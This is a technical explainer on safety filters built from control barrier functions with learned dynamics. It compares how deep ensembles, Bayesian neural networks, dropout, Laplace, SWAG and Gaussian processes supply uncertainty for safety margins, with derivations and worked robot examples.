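# Neural-network ensembles and Bayesian neural networks as safety margins in barrier conditions

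## Barrier conditions checked on a learned model

A barrier condition is a rule from control theory that limits how fast a controlled system, such as a robot arm or a car, may approach the edge of the set of states its designer considers safe. A computer can check the rule before every action if it can predict where the action will lead. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, that prediction often comes from a model fitted to data. Because the model may be wrong, engineers tighten the rule by a safety margin. One way to set the margin is to base it on how much several predictions of the same next state differ. The predictions can come from an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained separately on the same task, or from a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each.

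### The safe set and the barrier condition

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with future actions, determines its future. A pendulum's state is its angle and the rate at which the angle is changing. A safe set contains only acceptable states, and from each of them some sequence of actions keeps the system in the set forever. The set therefore excludes unacceptable states, such as a car being off the track, and also any state from which the system cannot avoid reaching an unacceptable one. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small vehicle on a race track. The faster the vehicle drives, the further the edge of the safe set is from the track boundary, because a fast vehicle needs room to brake or turn.

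A barrier function h assigns each state a number that is non-negative exactly when the state is in the safe set. Usually, h is zero on the boundary of the set and grows towards the interior. Wang and colleagues note that there is no general method for finding a valid h, and most work on margins assumes that the designer supplies one.

A controller makes the safe set forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in the set remains in it. According to the history in Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, Nagumo worked out in the 1940s when this happens: at every point on the edge, h must not be falling. That leaves open what a controller should do before it reaches the edge. Some later methods forbade h to fall anywhere, which is safe but far too strict, since the system could then never move closer to the edge than it already was. The modern barrier condition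 lets h fall, by an amount that shrinks as h shrinks. For a system that moves in steps from state xₜ to xₜ₊₁, it reads

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) h(xₜ), with α between 0 and 1.

Two lines show why this is enough. Applying the condition twice, and then t times, gives

h(x₂) ≥ (1 − α) h(x₁) ≥ (1 − α)² h(x₀),

h(xₜ) ≥ (1 − α)ᵗ h(x₀) ≥ 0.

The last inequality holds because the system starts in the safe set, where h(x₀) is non-negative. In one step, h cannot fall if α = 0 but can drop to zero if α = 1. In continuous time, the condition is dh/dt ≥ −λh for some positive λ, which similarly gives h(t) ≥ e^(−λt) h(0). For a controller that acts every Δt seconds, the two versions match when 1 − α = e^(−λΔt).

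### The safety filter

A safety filter enforces the condition on a controller designed for some other purpose. At each step the policy, the rule that maps states to actions, proposes an action, and the filter replaces it by the nearest one that satisfies the barrier condition:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² over the permitted actions u, subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(current state).

If the proposal already satisfies the condition, it goes through unchanged.

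Suppose a cart must not cross a painted line. Its distance to the line is h metres, and the action u is its speed towards the line in metres per second. The controller acts ten times a second, so h falls by 0.1u per step. With α = 0.1, the condition h − 0.1u ≥ 0.9h reduces to u ≤ h. The filter therefore leaves a proposed speed of 0.8 m/s unchanged when the cart is a metre from the line, but cuts it to 0.5 m/s at half a metre.

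How hard the optimisation is depends on the dynamics. Many mechanical systems are control-affine, meaning that the action enters linearly: the next state is f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes what the system does if left alone and g what the action adds. If h is affine as well, h(x) = p·x + q for a fixed vector p and number q, the barrier condition becomes

p·f(x) + p·g(x)u + q ≥ (1 − α) h(x).

When the controller chooses u, everything else in this line is a known number. A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves fast enough to run inside a control loop.

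Both assumptions matter in discrete time. If h is nonlinear, h(f(x) + g(x)u) is nonlinear in u. When Agrawal and Sreenath carried barrier functions over from continuous time in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems* (2017), the filter therefore became a nonlinear programme, which Wang and colleagues describe as generally nonconvex. In continuous time, by contrast, the rate of change of h is its gradient times the velocity f(x) + g(x)u, so it is linear in u whatever the shape of h. A common compromise is to replace the discrete condition with its linear approximation. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) bounds the resulting error using the second derivative of h, so that a designer can allow for it.

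### Replacing the dynamics by a model

Unlike in the cases so far, the filter in model-based reinforcement learning does not have the true dynamics. The learner runs its current policy and records transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. It fits a model to these records, uses the model to improve the policy, runs the new policy to gather more transitions, and repeats. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) contrasts this with model-free learning, which adjusts the policy directly from experienced rewards. Using a model reduces the number of trials needed on the real system but introduces model bias, where a policy performs well on the model and poorly on the real machine.

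For the filter, the change looks small. It evaluates h at the predicted next state x̂ₜ₊₁ because the true xₜ₊₁ does not exist yet:

h(x̂ₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) h(xₜ).

But the two-line argument above is about the true next state. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists the requirements for forward invariance: a safe starting state, a valid barrier function, valid dynamics, feasible actions, sufficient regularity and consistent timing. With a learned model, the dynamics may not be valid even when the other requirements are met.

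### What a prediction error costs

The damage from a wrong prediction has a simple ceiling. A function h has Lipschitz constant L if its value never changes by more than L times the distance between two states. If the predicted and the true next state are at most e apart, then

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ h(x̂ₜ₊₁) − L·e.

Subtracting a margin m from the left side tightens the filter's condition to h(x̂ₜ₊₁) − m ≥ (1 − α) h(xₜ). If m is at least L·e, the true next state satisfies the original condition, and the proof of invariance holds again.

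Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, prove the corresponding result without a margin, for controllers designed on a compressed model of a larger system. If the model's error never exceeds e, the invariant set is the enlarged one where h ≥ −L·e/α. The error is divided by α because it accumulates. It pushes the system outward at every step, while the barrier condition pulls the system back by only a fraction α of its distance from the edge.

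Suppose the cart is on a sloping floor and at every step rolls 3 cm further towards the line than its model predicts. The filter still permits u = h, so if the policy keeps pushing forward, each step changes the true distance from h to 0.9h − 0.03. The cart comes to rest 30 cm beyond the line, ten times the one-step error. A margin of 3 cm lowers the permitted speed to h − 0.3. Each step then changes the true distance from h to 0.9h, which never becomes negative. On a level floor, though, the same margin stops the cart 30 cm short of the line for no benefit.

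A margin of the right size exists, but nobody knows e. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) measures the shortfall in h directly, without a Lipschitz constant. The shortfall is the amount by which h at the true next state falls below h at the predicted one, and a margin at least this large is sufficient. But the shortfall can be measured only after the action, and it depends on the action, which depends on the margin. In the paper's simulated maze, where a disturbance displaces the robot at each step, a filter with no margin had a barrier-condition violation rate of 24.9% and took 48.7 seconds on average to finish. With a margin known beforehand to cover the worst case, the violation rate was zero and the average time was 54.4 seconds. A larger margin can also leave the filter with no permitted action.

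### Uncertainty and guarantees

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the dynamics that more data could reduce. For example, the cart's model lacks the slope, which a few recorded runs would reveal. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more data cannot remove, such as gusts of wind that push the cart differently each time. Here, model error means the difference between the model's mean prediction and the true expected next state. It excludes the gusts, so a margin that covers model error completely can still fail on a bad gust. If the noise is unbounded, no finite margin can guarantee safety at every step, and guarantees become probabilities over a limited time, as in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023).

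Since e is unknown, the filter needs an estimate of it that is small in states where data are plentiful and large elsewhere. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that returns a mean and a standard deviation for every input. The standard deviation shrinks near recorded data, so it can serve as this estimate. In an ensemble, the disagreement among the networks can be used instead. In a Bayesian neural network, it is the spread of predictions across the network's distribution over weights. In practice, this distribution is an approximate posterior, used because the exact Bayesian posterior is intractable.

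How useful such a standard deviation is depends on whether it comes with a coverage figure or an error bound. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the predicted interval. Intervals with 95% coverage on a test set may still miss the true value at every state in one small region, so a controller that stays in that region would always be using wrong intervals. An error bound is much stronger. It states that, with a given probability, the model error stays below k times the predicted standard deviation everywhere in a region at once. Forward invariance needs an error bound because one bad step can be enough to leave the safe set. Gaussian processes have a theorem that gives such a bound under certain assumptions.

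Guarantees that hold only on average over time have the same problem. Trakas and colleagues compared their method with adaptive conformal inference, which widens or narrows the margin according to how often recent predictions missed. They set it to let the shortfall exceed the margin in 30% of steps on average. In 99.5% of the runs, the probability of a miss was above 30% in at least one step. The guarantee allows this because low-risk steps can offset high-risk ones in the long-run average.

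### The filter of Cheng and colleagues

The historical starting point for margins of this kind in reinforcement learning is a filter with a Gaussian process inside. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, write the next state as f(x) + g(x)u + d(x), where f and g form a known but possibly poor model and d is everything that model misses. A Gaussian process learns d from recorded transitions and supplies a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each component of the state. With an affine h, the filter is a quadratic programme whose constraint reads

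p·(f(x) + g(x)u + μ(x)) + q − k |p|·σ(x) ≥ (1 − α) h(x).

The margin is k |p|·σ(x), where |p| contains the absolute values of the entries of p. It has the same form as L times e, since |p| measures how strongly h responds to an error in each component and kσ(x) replaces the unknown error. Cheng and colleagues also add a heavily penalised slack variable ε, so the programme still has a solution when the actuators are too weak to satisfy the constraint. The guarantee then applies only to the larger set h ≥ −ε/α, with ε at its largest value.

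The first test used a simulated pendulum that had to stay within one radian of upright, with a starting model that overstated both mass and length by 40%. Under two standard learning algorithms, the pendulum repeatedly left the safe region during training, but it never did so when the filter was added. Early in training, the filtered pendulum stayed near the edge of the region because the policy was poor and the filter made only the smallest necessary correction. By the end, the policy was safe on its own and the filter had stopped intervening. In the second test, the learner drove the fourth car in a simulated line of five, and the filter enforced a two-metre gap. The filter maintained that gap in every run, while almost all the unfiltered runs ended in collisions. The policy learners in both tests were model-free, so only the filter used the learned dynamics.

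The 95% confidence that Cheng and colleagues assign to k = 2 applies to a single state. It does not justify their conclusion that the safe set is forward invariant with 95% probability, because invariance concerns every state on the trajectory. If errors exceeded the margin independently at each step, a run of 100 steps would avoid every such miss with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. That figure is too pessimistic, since errors at neighbouring states are correlated and a miss does no harm when the system is far from the edge of the safe set. Still, extending the guarantee to a whole trajectory requires an error bound over a region, which k = 2 does not supply. The absence of violations in two simulations is evidence that the margin was large enough for those two systems.

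The computation a Gaussian process requires grows with the cube of the number of data points, so Cheng and colleagues trained theirs on only the latest batch of about 1,000. They say that any model with quantifiable uncertainty bounds could replace it, and give the example of neural networks with dropout, which switches off random units so that repeated predictions differ. The quadratic programme would keep its form as long as the network predicts only d(x) and also supplies σ(x), but showing that the error stays below kσ(x) would require a separate proof.

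## How neural networks produce a spread of predictions

An ordinary neural network cannot replace the Gaussian process in the filter of Cheng and colleagues, because it returns one prediction for each input and no standard deviation. Some methods obtain a standard deviation by training several networks, and others by varying the weights of a single network. Below, x is the network's whole input (the state and action together), and y is one component of the next state.

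### Networks that output a variance

The smallest change is to give the network a second output. Besides the mean μ(x) it returns a variance σ²(x), and training treats each recorded y as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. The loss for one record is the negative logarithm of the Gaussian likelihood:

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + constant.

The first term penalises a large variance, so the network cannot lower its loss by predicting a large variance for every input. The second penalises an error more heavily when the predicted variance is small. For a given error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so σ²(x) settles near the average squared error among records with similar inputs. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train with this loss and add a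 minimum variance, such as 10⁻⁶, for numerical stability. A prediction takes one pass through the network and no sampling.

If gusts push the cart harder on one part of the floor, σ² will be larger there. Where the cart has never been, no data constrain σ², so its value is an extrapolation by the network. This output also does not separate noise from a poor fit. A network too small to follow the true dynamics makes systematic errors, and minimizing the loss increases σ² to account for them.

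### Deep ensembles

Repeating the training shows how much the mean prediction itself could have come out differently. In a deep ensemble, M networks start from different random weights, and each trains on the whole dataset in its own shuffled order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend M = 5. At prediction time every network processes the same input, and the ensemble's prediction is the equal mixture of their normal distributions, with mean and variance

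μ\*(x) = (1/M) Σ μₘ(x),

σ\*²(x) = (1/M) Σ (σₘ²(x) + μₘ²(x)) − μ\*²(x).

Training, memory and prediction all cost M times as much as for one network, although the networks can run in parallel.

Bootstrapping, an older way to make the members differ, trains each network on its own dataset of N records drawn with replacement from the original N. A record's chance of never being drawn is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37% for large N, so each network trains on only about 63% of the distinct records. This loss of data is worthwhile for models that would otherwise all come out the same. But neural networks that start from different weights already reach different solutions, and bootstrapping made the results worse in the experiments of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues.

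Five networks give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the mean predictions of different training runs follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation computed from five of them is typically off by about a third, and so is any margin proportional to it.

### Splitting the variance in two

The mixture variance separates into two parts. Since μ\* is the average of the μₘ, the average of μₘ² minus μ\*² equals the average of (μₘ − μ\*)². Therefore

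σ\*² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ\*)².

The first part is the average of the members' variances and estimates the aleatoric uncertainty. The second part is the variance of their means, which equals the square of the ensemble disagreement, and estimates the epistemic uncertainty. The identity holds for any distribution over network weights, with the averages taken over that distribution, so it applies to every method in this section.

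Suppose five networks predict that the cart will next be 88, 90, 91, 92 and 94 cm from the line, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 cm. Their mean is 91 cm. The aleatoric part of the variance is 1.5² = 2.25 and the epistemic part is (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9)/5 = 4, so the total variance is 6.25 and the total standard deviation is 2.5 cm. Networks trained only on squared error have no variance output, so they would give only the epistemic part. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested such networks on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³ and got worse uncertainty estimates than with learned variances.

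More data shrink only the epistemic part. Take the simplest case, where the one unknown is the cart's drift per step. Before any measurement the drift has a normal distribution with variance v, and each measurement adds noise of variance s². After n measurements, Bayes' rule gives

variance of the drift = 1 / (n/s² + 1/v).

With a prior standard deviation of 10 cm and noise of 2 cm, one measurement reduces the uncertainty about the drift to 1.96 cm and a hundred reduce it to 0.2 cm. New measurements will still scatter by 2 cm around the true drift, however many came before. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates this with a fair coin. After many flips, the belief about its bias concentrates near one half, but the next flip is still uncertain.

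Designers of barrier controllers have used the two parts differently. Fan, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Safety Critical Systems*, combine both into one σ and assume that it captures all the remaining model error. Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, keep them separate. Their ensemble evaluates candidate settings that control how fast h may fall. The controller first discards candidates on which the networks disagree too much, then applies a separate risk test to the aleatoric part.

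### What the disagreement reflects

The networks in an ordinary ensemble have the same architecture and train on the same data. They differ in their starting weights and the order of the training records, so their disagreement measures how much the result of training depends on those two random choices. Near the data, their predictions are similar because every network has to fit the same records. Further away, each prediction depends on the network's starting weights and how the architecture extrapolates. Disagreement therefore usually grows with distance from the data, as a safety margin should, but the networks are not a sample of all the dynamics that could have produced the records.

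Osband and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every recorded reward is zero. Every bootstrapped dataset then contains only zeros, and all the networks may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in unvisited states. The same problem could arise for a cart with records only from the level part of its floor. Networks trained to predict its missing drift might all predict no drift on the slope too.

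Bayesian inference avoids this by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over possible functions that is broad before any data arrive. The data narrow it only where they are informative about the function. Osband and colleagues add a prior to the ensemble by giving each member a second network with random weights that never change. Training adjusts only the first network, so that the sum of the two fits a noisy or resampled copy of the data. The trained network cancels the random one at inputs with plenty of data, but the data don't force it to do so elsewhere, so the members' predictions differ there. For a model that is linear in its weights, with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, they prove that each member is an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior, provided that training also penalises large weights by the right amount. Neural networks are not linear in their weights,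 so for them the proof is only a sanity check.

Anchored ensembles put the randomness into the penalty. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, draw a random weight vector from the prior for each member j, its anchor, and minimise

(1/N) Σ (yₙ − ŷⱼ(xₙ))² + (1/N) Σ (s²/vᵢ) (θⱼᵢ − aⱼᵢ)²,

where θⱼᵢ is weight i of the member, aⱼᵢ its anchor, vᵢ its prior variance and s² the noise variance. The first sum runs over the records and the second over the weights. A weight that the data do not constrain stays at its anchor, so across the ensemble such weights keep the whole spread of the prior.

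The method understates the spread of weights that the data constrain. For one weight with prior variance v and true posterior variance w, the ensemble's variance is w²/v, which is smaller than w by the factor w/v. In the drift example with one measurement, the ensemble would give 0.38 cm instead of 1.96 cm. Pearce and colleagues prove that the ensemble's variance is exact for weights that the data do not constrain, and also when weights are perfectly correlated. They argue that both conditions hold partially in neural networks, and in their small tests the predictions look very similar to those of exact methods. A wider distribution of anchors would remove the bias, but choosing it requires knowing in advance how tightly the data will constrain each weight.

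### When an ensemble is a Bayesian posterior

Much more is known about networks with infinitely wide hidden layers. Before training, such a network with random weights is a draw from a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel K, a function that gives the covariance between the outputs at any two inputs. Training depends on a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel Θ. Its value Θ(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients of the output at x and at x′ with respect to the weights, so it measures how much a weight change that corrects the prediction at x′ also changes the prediction at x.

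He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, start from an exact formula for what the trained network becomes. With squared-error loss, very small gradient steps, a suitable scaling of the weights and training to convergence, it is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is the network before training, X the recorded inputs and Y the recorded outputs. Separating the terms gives a mean that is the same for every member, Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y, and a remainder that differs between members:

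f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ f₀(X).

The remainder is the part of the random starting function that training does not remove. It is zero at the recorded inputs and usually grows away from them. Because it does not contain Y, the disagreement in this limit depends on the recorded inputs but not on the measured values, so unusual measurements do not widen it. The same is true of a Gaussian process whose kernel is fixed beforehand.

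The members of a standard deep ensemble cannot be interpreted as samples from a Gaussian-process posterior, even at infinite width. That would require the kernel K, which generates the starting functions, to be a multiple of the kernel Θ, which governs training, but K reflects only the last layer's contribution to Θ. Training only the last layer gives a posterior with prior kernel K but leaves the earlier layers random. He and colleagues instead add the missing randomness. They draw a second set of starting weights, set its last layer to zero, multiply it by the gradient of the untrained network and add the resulting function to the output, where it stays fixed during training. Each infinitely wide member is then an exact sample from the posterior with prior kernel Θ. If the measurements are noisy, training must also add noise to the recorded outputs and penalise movement away from the starting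 weights.

He and colleagues prove that with noise-free data the variance of a standard ensemble is at most that of the modified ensemble and at least that of the ensemble in which only the last layer learns. These two bounds are the variances of true posteriors with different priors. Whether the standard ensemble is overconfident depends on which prior suits the system, and the theorem does not show which one does.

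The two kinds of ensemble also behaved differently in finite networks. With hidden layers 512 units wide and 20 training points in two clusters, only the modified ensemble reproduced the variance of the posterior with kernel Θ. The standard ensemble was overconfident away from the data. In a test on flight delays from 2008, networks trained on the first 700,000 records predicted delays later in the year. The modified ensemble did slightly worse than the standard one when conditions had barely changed, but better as they moved further from the training data. On a harder image task, the two ensembles showed no clear difference in how well confidence tracked error. The theory covers networks whose weights hardly move during training, so it describes many practical networks poorly.

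Not everyone thinks that ensembles need this repair. Wilson and Izmailov, whom He and colleagues cite, argued in 2020 that ordinary deep ensembles already approximate the Bayesian predictive distribution. The two positions are compatible if the approximation is allowed to be loose enough, but an approximation with an unknown error does not help to prove that a margin is sufficient.

### Spread from a single network

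Monte Carlo dropout is the method that Cheng and colleagues had in mind. Engineers originally used dropout only during training, to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on at prediction time and run the same input through the network T times, switching off different units each time. The mean prediction is the average of the runs. The variance is their sample variance plus a constant 1/τ for the noise, with

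τ = p l² / (2Nλ),

where p is the probability of keeping a unit, l a length scale that belongs to the prior, N the number of records and λ the strength of the penalty on large weights. The method needs only one trained network, and the T runs can take place in parallel.

Gal and Ghahramani interpret the random switching as an approximate posterior for a deep Gaussian process, which is a stack of Gaussian processes. The size of the spread still depends heavily on design choices. On a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, they plotted a band of two standard deviations for one network, but used eight for a network with a different activation function so that its band would be visible. A scaling factor k that suits the first network would suit the second poorly.

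A more basic objection, from Osband and colleagues, is that dropout with a fixed rate and a fixed penalty gives the same distribution of predictions whether the network is trained on a dataset or on a hundred copies of it. In the drift example, the uncertainty should fall from 1.96 to 0.2 cm when a hundred measurements replace one, but if all hundred happened to be equal, the dropout spread would not change. Osband and colleagues call the result "somewhat contrived" and say that later versions of dropout, which learn the rate from the data, improve the approximation without bounding its error.

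Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions over the weights and searches it for the member closest to the true posterior. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, give each weight its own normal distribution q, independent of the others, and minimise

KL(q ‖ prior) − E_q[log P(data | weights)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The first term keeps q near the prior, and the second favors weights that explain the data. Each training step samples every weight by multiplying a standard normal draw by the weight's standard deviation and adding its mean, then adjusts the mean and standard deviation by gradient descent. Storing these two values for each weight doubles the number of parameters. At prediction time, the program draws several sets of weights, runs the network with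 each, and computes the mean and variance of the outputs, as for an ensemble.

Treating the weights as independent distorts the spread of predictions. Suppose the true posterior gives two weights a variance of 1 each and a correlation of −0.9, because the data determine their sum well and their difference badly. The best independent approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.19, so the sum and the difference both have variance 0.38. The true variances are 0.2 for the sum and 3.8 for the difference. A prediction that depends on the difference would therefore have a variance ten times too small, and one that depends on the sum would have a variance nearly twice too large.

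The Laplace approximation keeps the correlations between weights and needs no special training. It measures how sharply the loss curves around a trained network's weights. The approximate posterior is a normal distribution centred on those weights, and its covariance Σ is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix that describes this curvature. The variance is small in directions where the loss rises steeply and large where it is flat. The epistemic variance of a prediction can then be calculated without sampling as approximately JᵀΣJ, where J is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The software package *laplax* (2025) implements the approximation for networks written in JAX, a programming library, and credits the method to MacKay's work of 1992.

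SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) estimates a similar distribution from the path of training. In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) record the weights as gradient descent continues with a modified learning rate. They then fit a normal distribution, using the average of the recorded weights as its mean and their scatter to estimate its covariance. *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) describes the simplest version, in which the learning rate is high and constant, and the variance of each weight is the average of its squared values minus the square of its average. Predictions are made with weights drawn from this distribution. Maddox and colleagues found that it approximates the shape of the true posterior. However, a larger learning rate makes the weights vary more, so the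 spread also depends on a setting unrelated to the physical system.

Laplace and SWAG describe the neighbourhood of one trained solution, whereas ensemble members can reach quite different solutions. He et al. cite this difference as a proposed explanation for why deep ensembles, though less well justified as Bayesian methods, had outperformed the Bayesian neural networks available by 2020 on uncertainty estimates and on unfamiliar data.

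Ataei and Dhiman (2024), in *DADEE*, measured costs on a one-dimensional problem with networks of about 361 weights:

| Method | Parameters | Memory (bytes) | Training (s) | Prediction (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mean and variance | 722 | 2,888 | 0.038 | 0.002 |
| Deep ensemble | 1,805 | 7,220 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| Anchored ensemble | 1,805 | 14,440 | 0.191 | 0.004 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 433 | 1,732 | 0.042 | 0.021 |
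| Laplace approximation | 361 | 522,728 | 0.041 | 0.238 |
| SWAG | 361 | 18,772 | 0.021 | 0.051 |
| Gaussian process | 2 | 1,052,676 | 0.470 | 0.042 |

Timings on such small networks are a poor guide to larger ones, but the memory figures can be scaled up. The Laplace figure is exactly the memory needed to store 361 weights and a full 361 × 361 matrix at four bytes per number. For a million weights, the matrix alone would take four terabytes, so large networks need a simplified matrix. An ensemble's memory grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

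### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from the exact posterior instead of fitting a simpler distribution to it. The algorithm treats the weights as the position of a particle on a surface that is low where the posterior probability is high. It gives the particle a random push, uses the gradient to follow its motion for a number of steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the samples follow the posterior. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains that methods of this family need the posterior only up to a constant factor, which nobody can compute. Each accepted set of weights gives a prediction, and the mean and variance of these predictions are calculated as before.

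The samples are guaranteed to follow the true posterior only as the chain's length goes to infinity. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used the whole dataset for every gradient and spread the work over hundreds of TPUs, Google's specialised processors. That is too much computation for a learner that refits its dynamics model after every batch of transitions, so the method is mainly used to check methods that need less computation.

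Even an exact posterior depends on the prior and the architecture. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that Bayesian averaging assumes the true model is among those the prior allows, and that exact averaging may not be robust when this assumption fails and the data change. The study of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also cites evidence that "cold" posteriors, which are made more concentrated than Bayes' rule prescribes, can predict better than the standard posterior.

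## Margins proportional to the predicted standard deviation

The usual way to turn predictions into a margin is to multiply their standard deviation by a fixed factor k. A small example, which later sections reuse, shows the arithmetic.

### A robot near a wall

A robot moves along a line towards a wall at x = 0. Its position x is its distance from the wall in metres, so h(x) = x is a barrier function. At each step the controller commands a displacement u, and an unknown disturbance d adds to it:

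xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + u + d.

With α = 0.2 and the robot at x = 0.5, the barrier condition requires the next position to be at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Five networks predict disturbances of −0.02, −0.03, −0.03, −0.03 and −0.04. Their mean is −0.03 and their standard deviation 0.0071, if the sum of squared deviations is divided by four instead of five, the usual correction for a small sample. With k = 2 the margin is 0.0141, and the filter requires

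0.5 + u − 0.03 − 0.0141 ≥ 0.4,

which means u ≥ −0.0559. Without the margin, the limit would be −0.07. If the policy proposes −0.08, the filter commands −0.0559 and the predicted next position is 0.4141.

The margin covers every disturbance down to −0.0441, which includes all five predictions. It may not cover the true disturbance, because the networks' errors may be larger than the spread of their predictions. The calculation doesn't give a probability that the true disturbance is covered, so the choice of k = 2 is so far arbitrary.

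### From a probability to a cone constraint

For a Gaussian process, k follows from the probability with which the condition should hold. Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, derive it for a control-affine system in continuous time, where the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u. Cheng and colleagues took g as known and learned only a correction to f. Here the Gaussian process learns both. The quantity that must not be negative is the barrier expression

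C(u) = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + λh(x),

where ∇h is the gradient of h.

For a fixed state and action, h and its gradient are known numbers, and the only uncertain quantities are the entries of f(x) and g(x), which enter C linearly. The Gaussian process gives these entries a joint normal distribution. A weighted sum of jointly normal variables is normal, so C(u) is normal with mean μ_C(u) and standard deviation σ_C(u).

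Suppose the designer tolerates a probability δ that C is negative. The probability that C is at least zero is Φ(μ_C/σ_C), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Requiring this to be at least 1 − δ gives

μ_C(u) − k σ_C(u) ≥ 0, with k = Φ⁻¹(1 − δ).

For a required probability of 50%, k is zero and the filter uses only the mean. For 95%, k is 1.64, for 97.7% it is 2, and for 99% it is 2.33. The more familiar 95% for k = 2 is the probability that the error is within two standard deviations in either direction, but only errors that lower C can violate the condition.

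To find an action, the filter also needs to know how the mean and the standard deviation depend on u. Let v = (1, u) be the action with a 1 placed in front of it. Then C = a·v + λh, where the random vector a contains ∇h·f followed by the entries of ∇h·g. If a has mean ā and covariance matrix W, the mean of C is ā·v + λh and its variance is vᵀWv. The condition becomes

ā·v + λh − k‖W^(1/2) v‖ ≥ 0.

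This is a second-order cone constraint, which means that a linear function of the action must be at least as large as the length of a vector that is also linear in the action. When k is not negative, the actions that satisfy it form a convex set. The filter is then a second-order cone programme, a standard problem that can be solved in a number of iterations that grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. For the discrete-time condition with an affine h(x) = p·x + q, the same derivation works with p in place of ∇h.

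If g is known, as it is for the robot, σ_C does not depend on u, so the constraint is linear in u and the filter remains a quadratic programme. Cheng and colleagues' margin k|p|·σ also falls under this case. It is somewhat larger because it adds the standard deviations of the state's components as if all the errors were harmful at once. With two equally important components and independent errors, it is 1.41 times the margin derived above.

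When g is uncertain, the margin depends on the action. Suppose the command moves the robot by gu instead of u, and the models predict that g is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, uncorrelated with d. The standard deviation of the next position is then √(0.0071² + (0.1u)²), and the limit on u tightens from −0.0559 to −0.0524. The margin grows with the size of the command, even when the robot is retreating from the wall. If the standard deviation of g were above 0.5, a larger retreat would eventually add more to the margin than to the predicted position. The filter might then permit no action close to the wall. Dhiman and colleagues suggest that when no action is permitted, the controller should hand over to a human or collect more data.

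*Probabilistic Safety Constraints for Learned High Relative Degree System Dynamics* (Khojasteh, Dhiman and colleagues, 2019) presents an earlier version of the filter that squares the inequality, requiring μ_C ≥ 0 and μ_C² ≥ k²σ_C². Together, these conditions permit the same actions as the cone constraint, but the squared inequality alone also permits actions for which the mean is far below zero. In the example with an uncertain g, every displacement below −0.0934 satisfies the squared inequality, although the predicted next position is then under 0.38. The squared form can therefore make the solver's problem nonconvex, so the later paper replaced it.

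### Between one calculation and the next

The constraint applies at one instant, but a computer holds each action until it has calculated another. Dhiman and colleagues therefore require C to be at least a small reserve ζ and work out how long the reserve lasts. If the rate of change of the state has Lipschitz constant L_f, the state can move only so far in a given time, and C can fall only so far with it. The action remains valid for a time

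τ ≤ (1/L_f) ln(1 + L_f ζ / ((L_f + λ) L_h ‖ẋ‖)),

where L_h is an upper limit on the length of ∇h and ‖ẋ‖ is the current speed of the state. A fast system or a small reserve needs more frequent calculation. The Gaussian process also supplies a value of L_f that holds with a chosen probability. On a simulated car, though, this value was orders of magnitude larger than a numerical estimate, so a controller that relied on it would recalculate far more often than necessary. The probability that results covers one interval between calculations. A long run contains many of them, so this filter needs an error bound over a region just as Cheng and colleagues' does.

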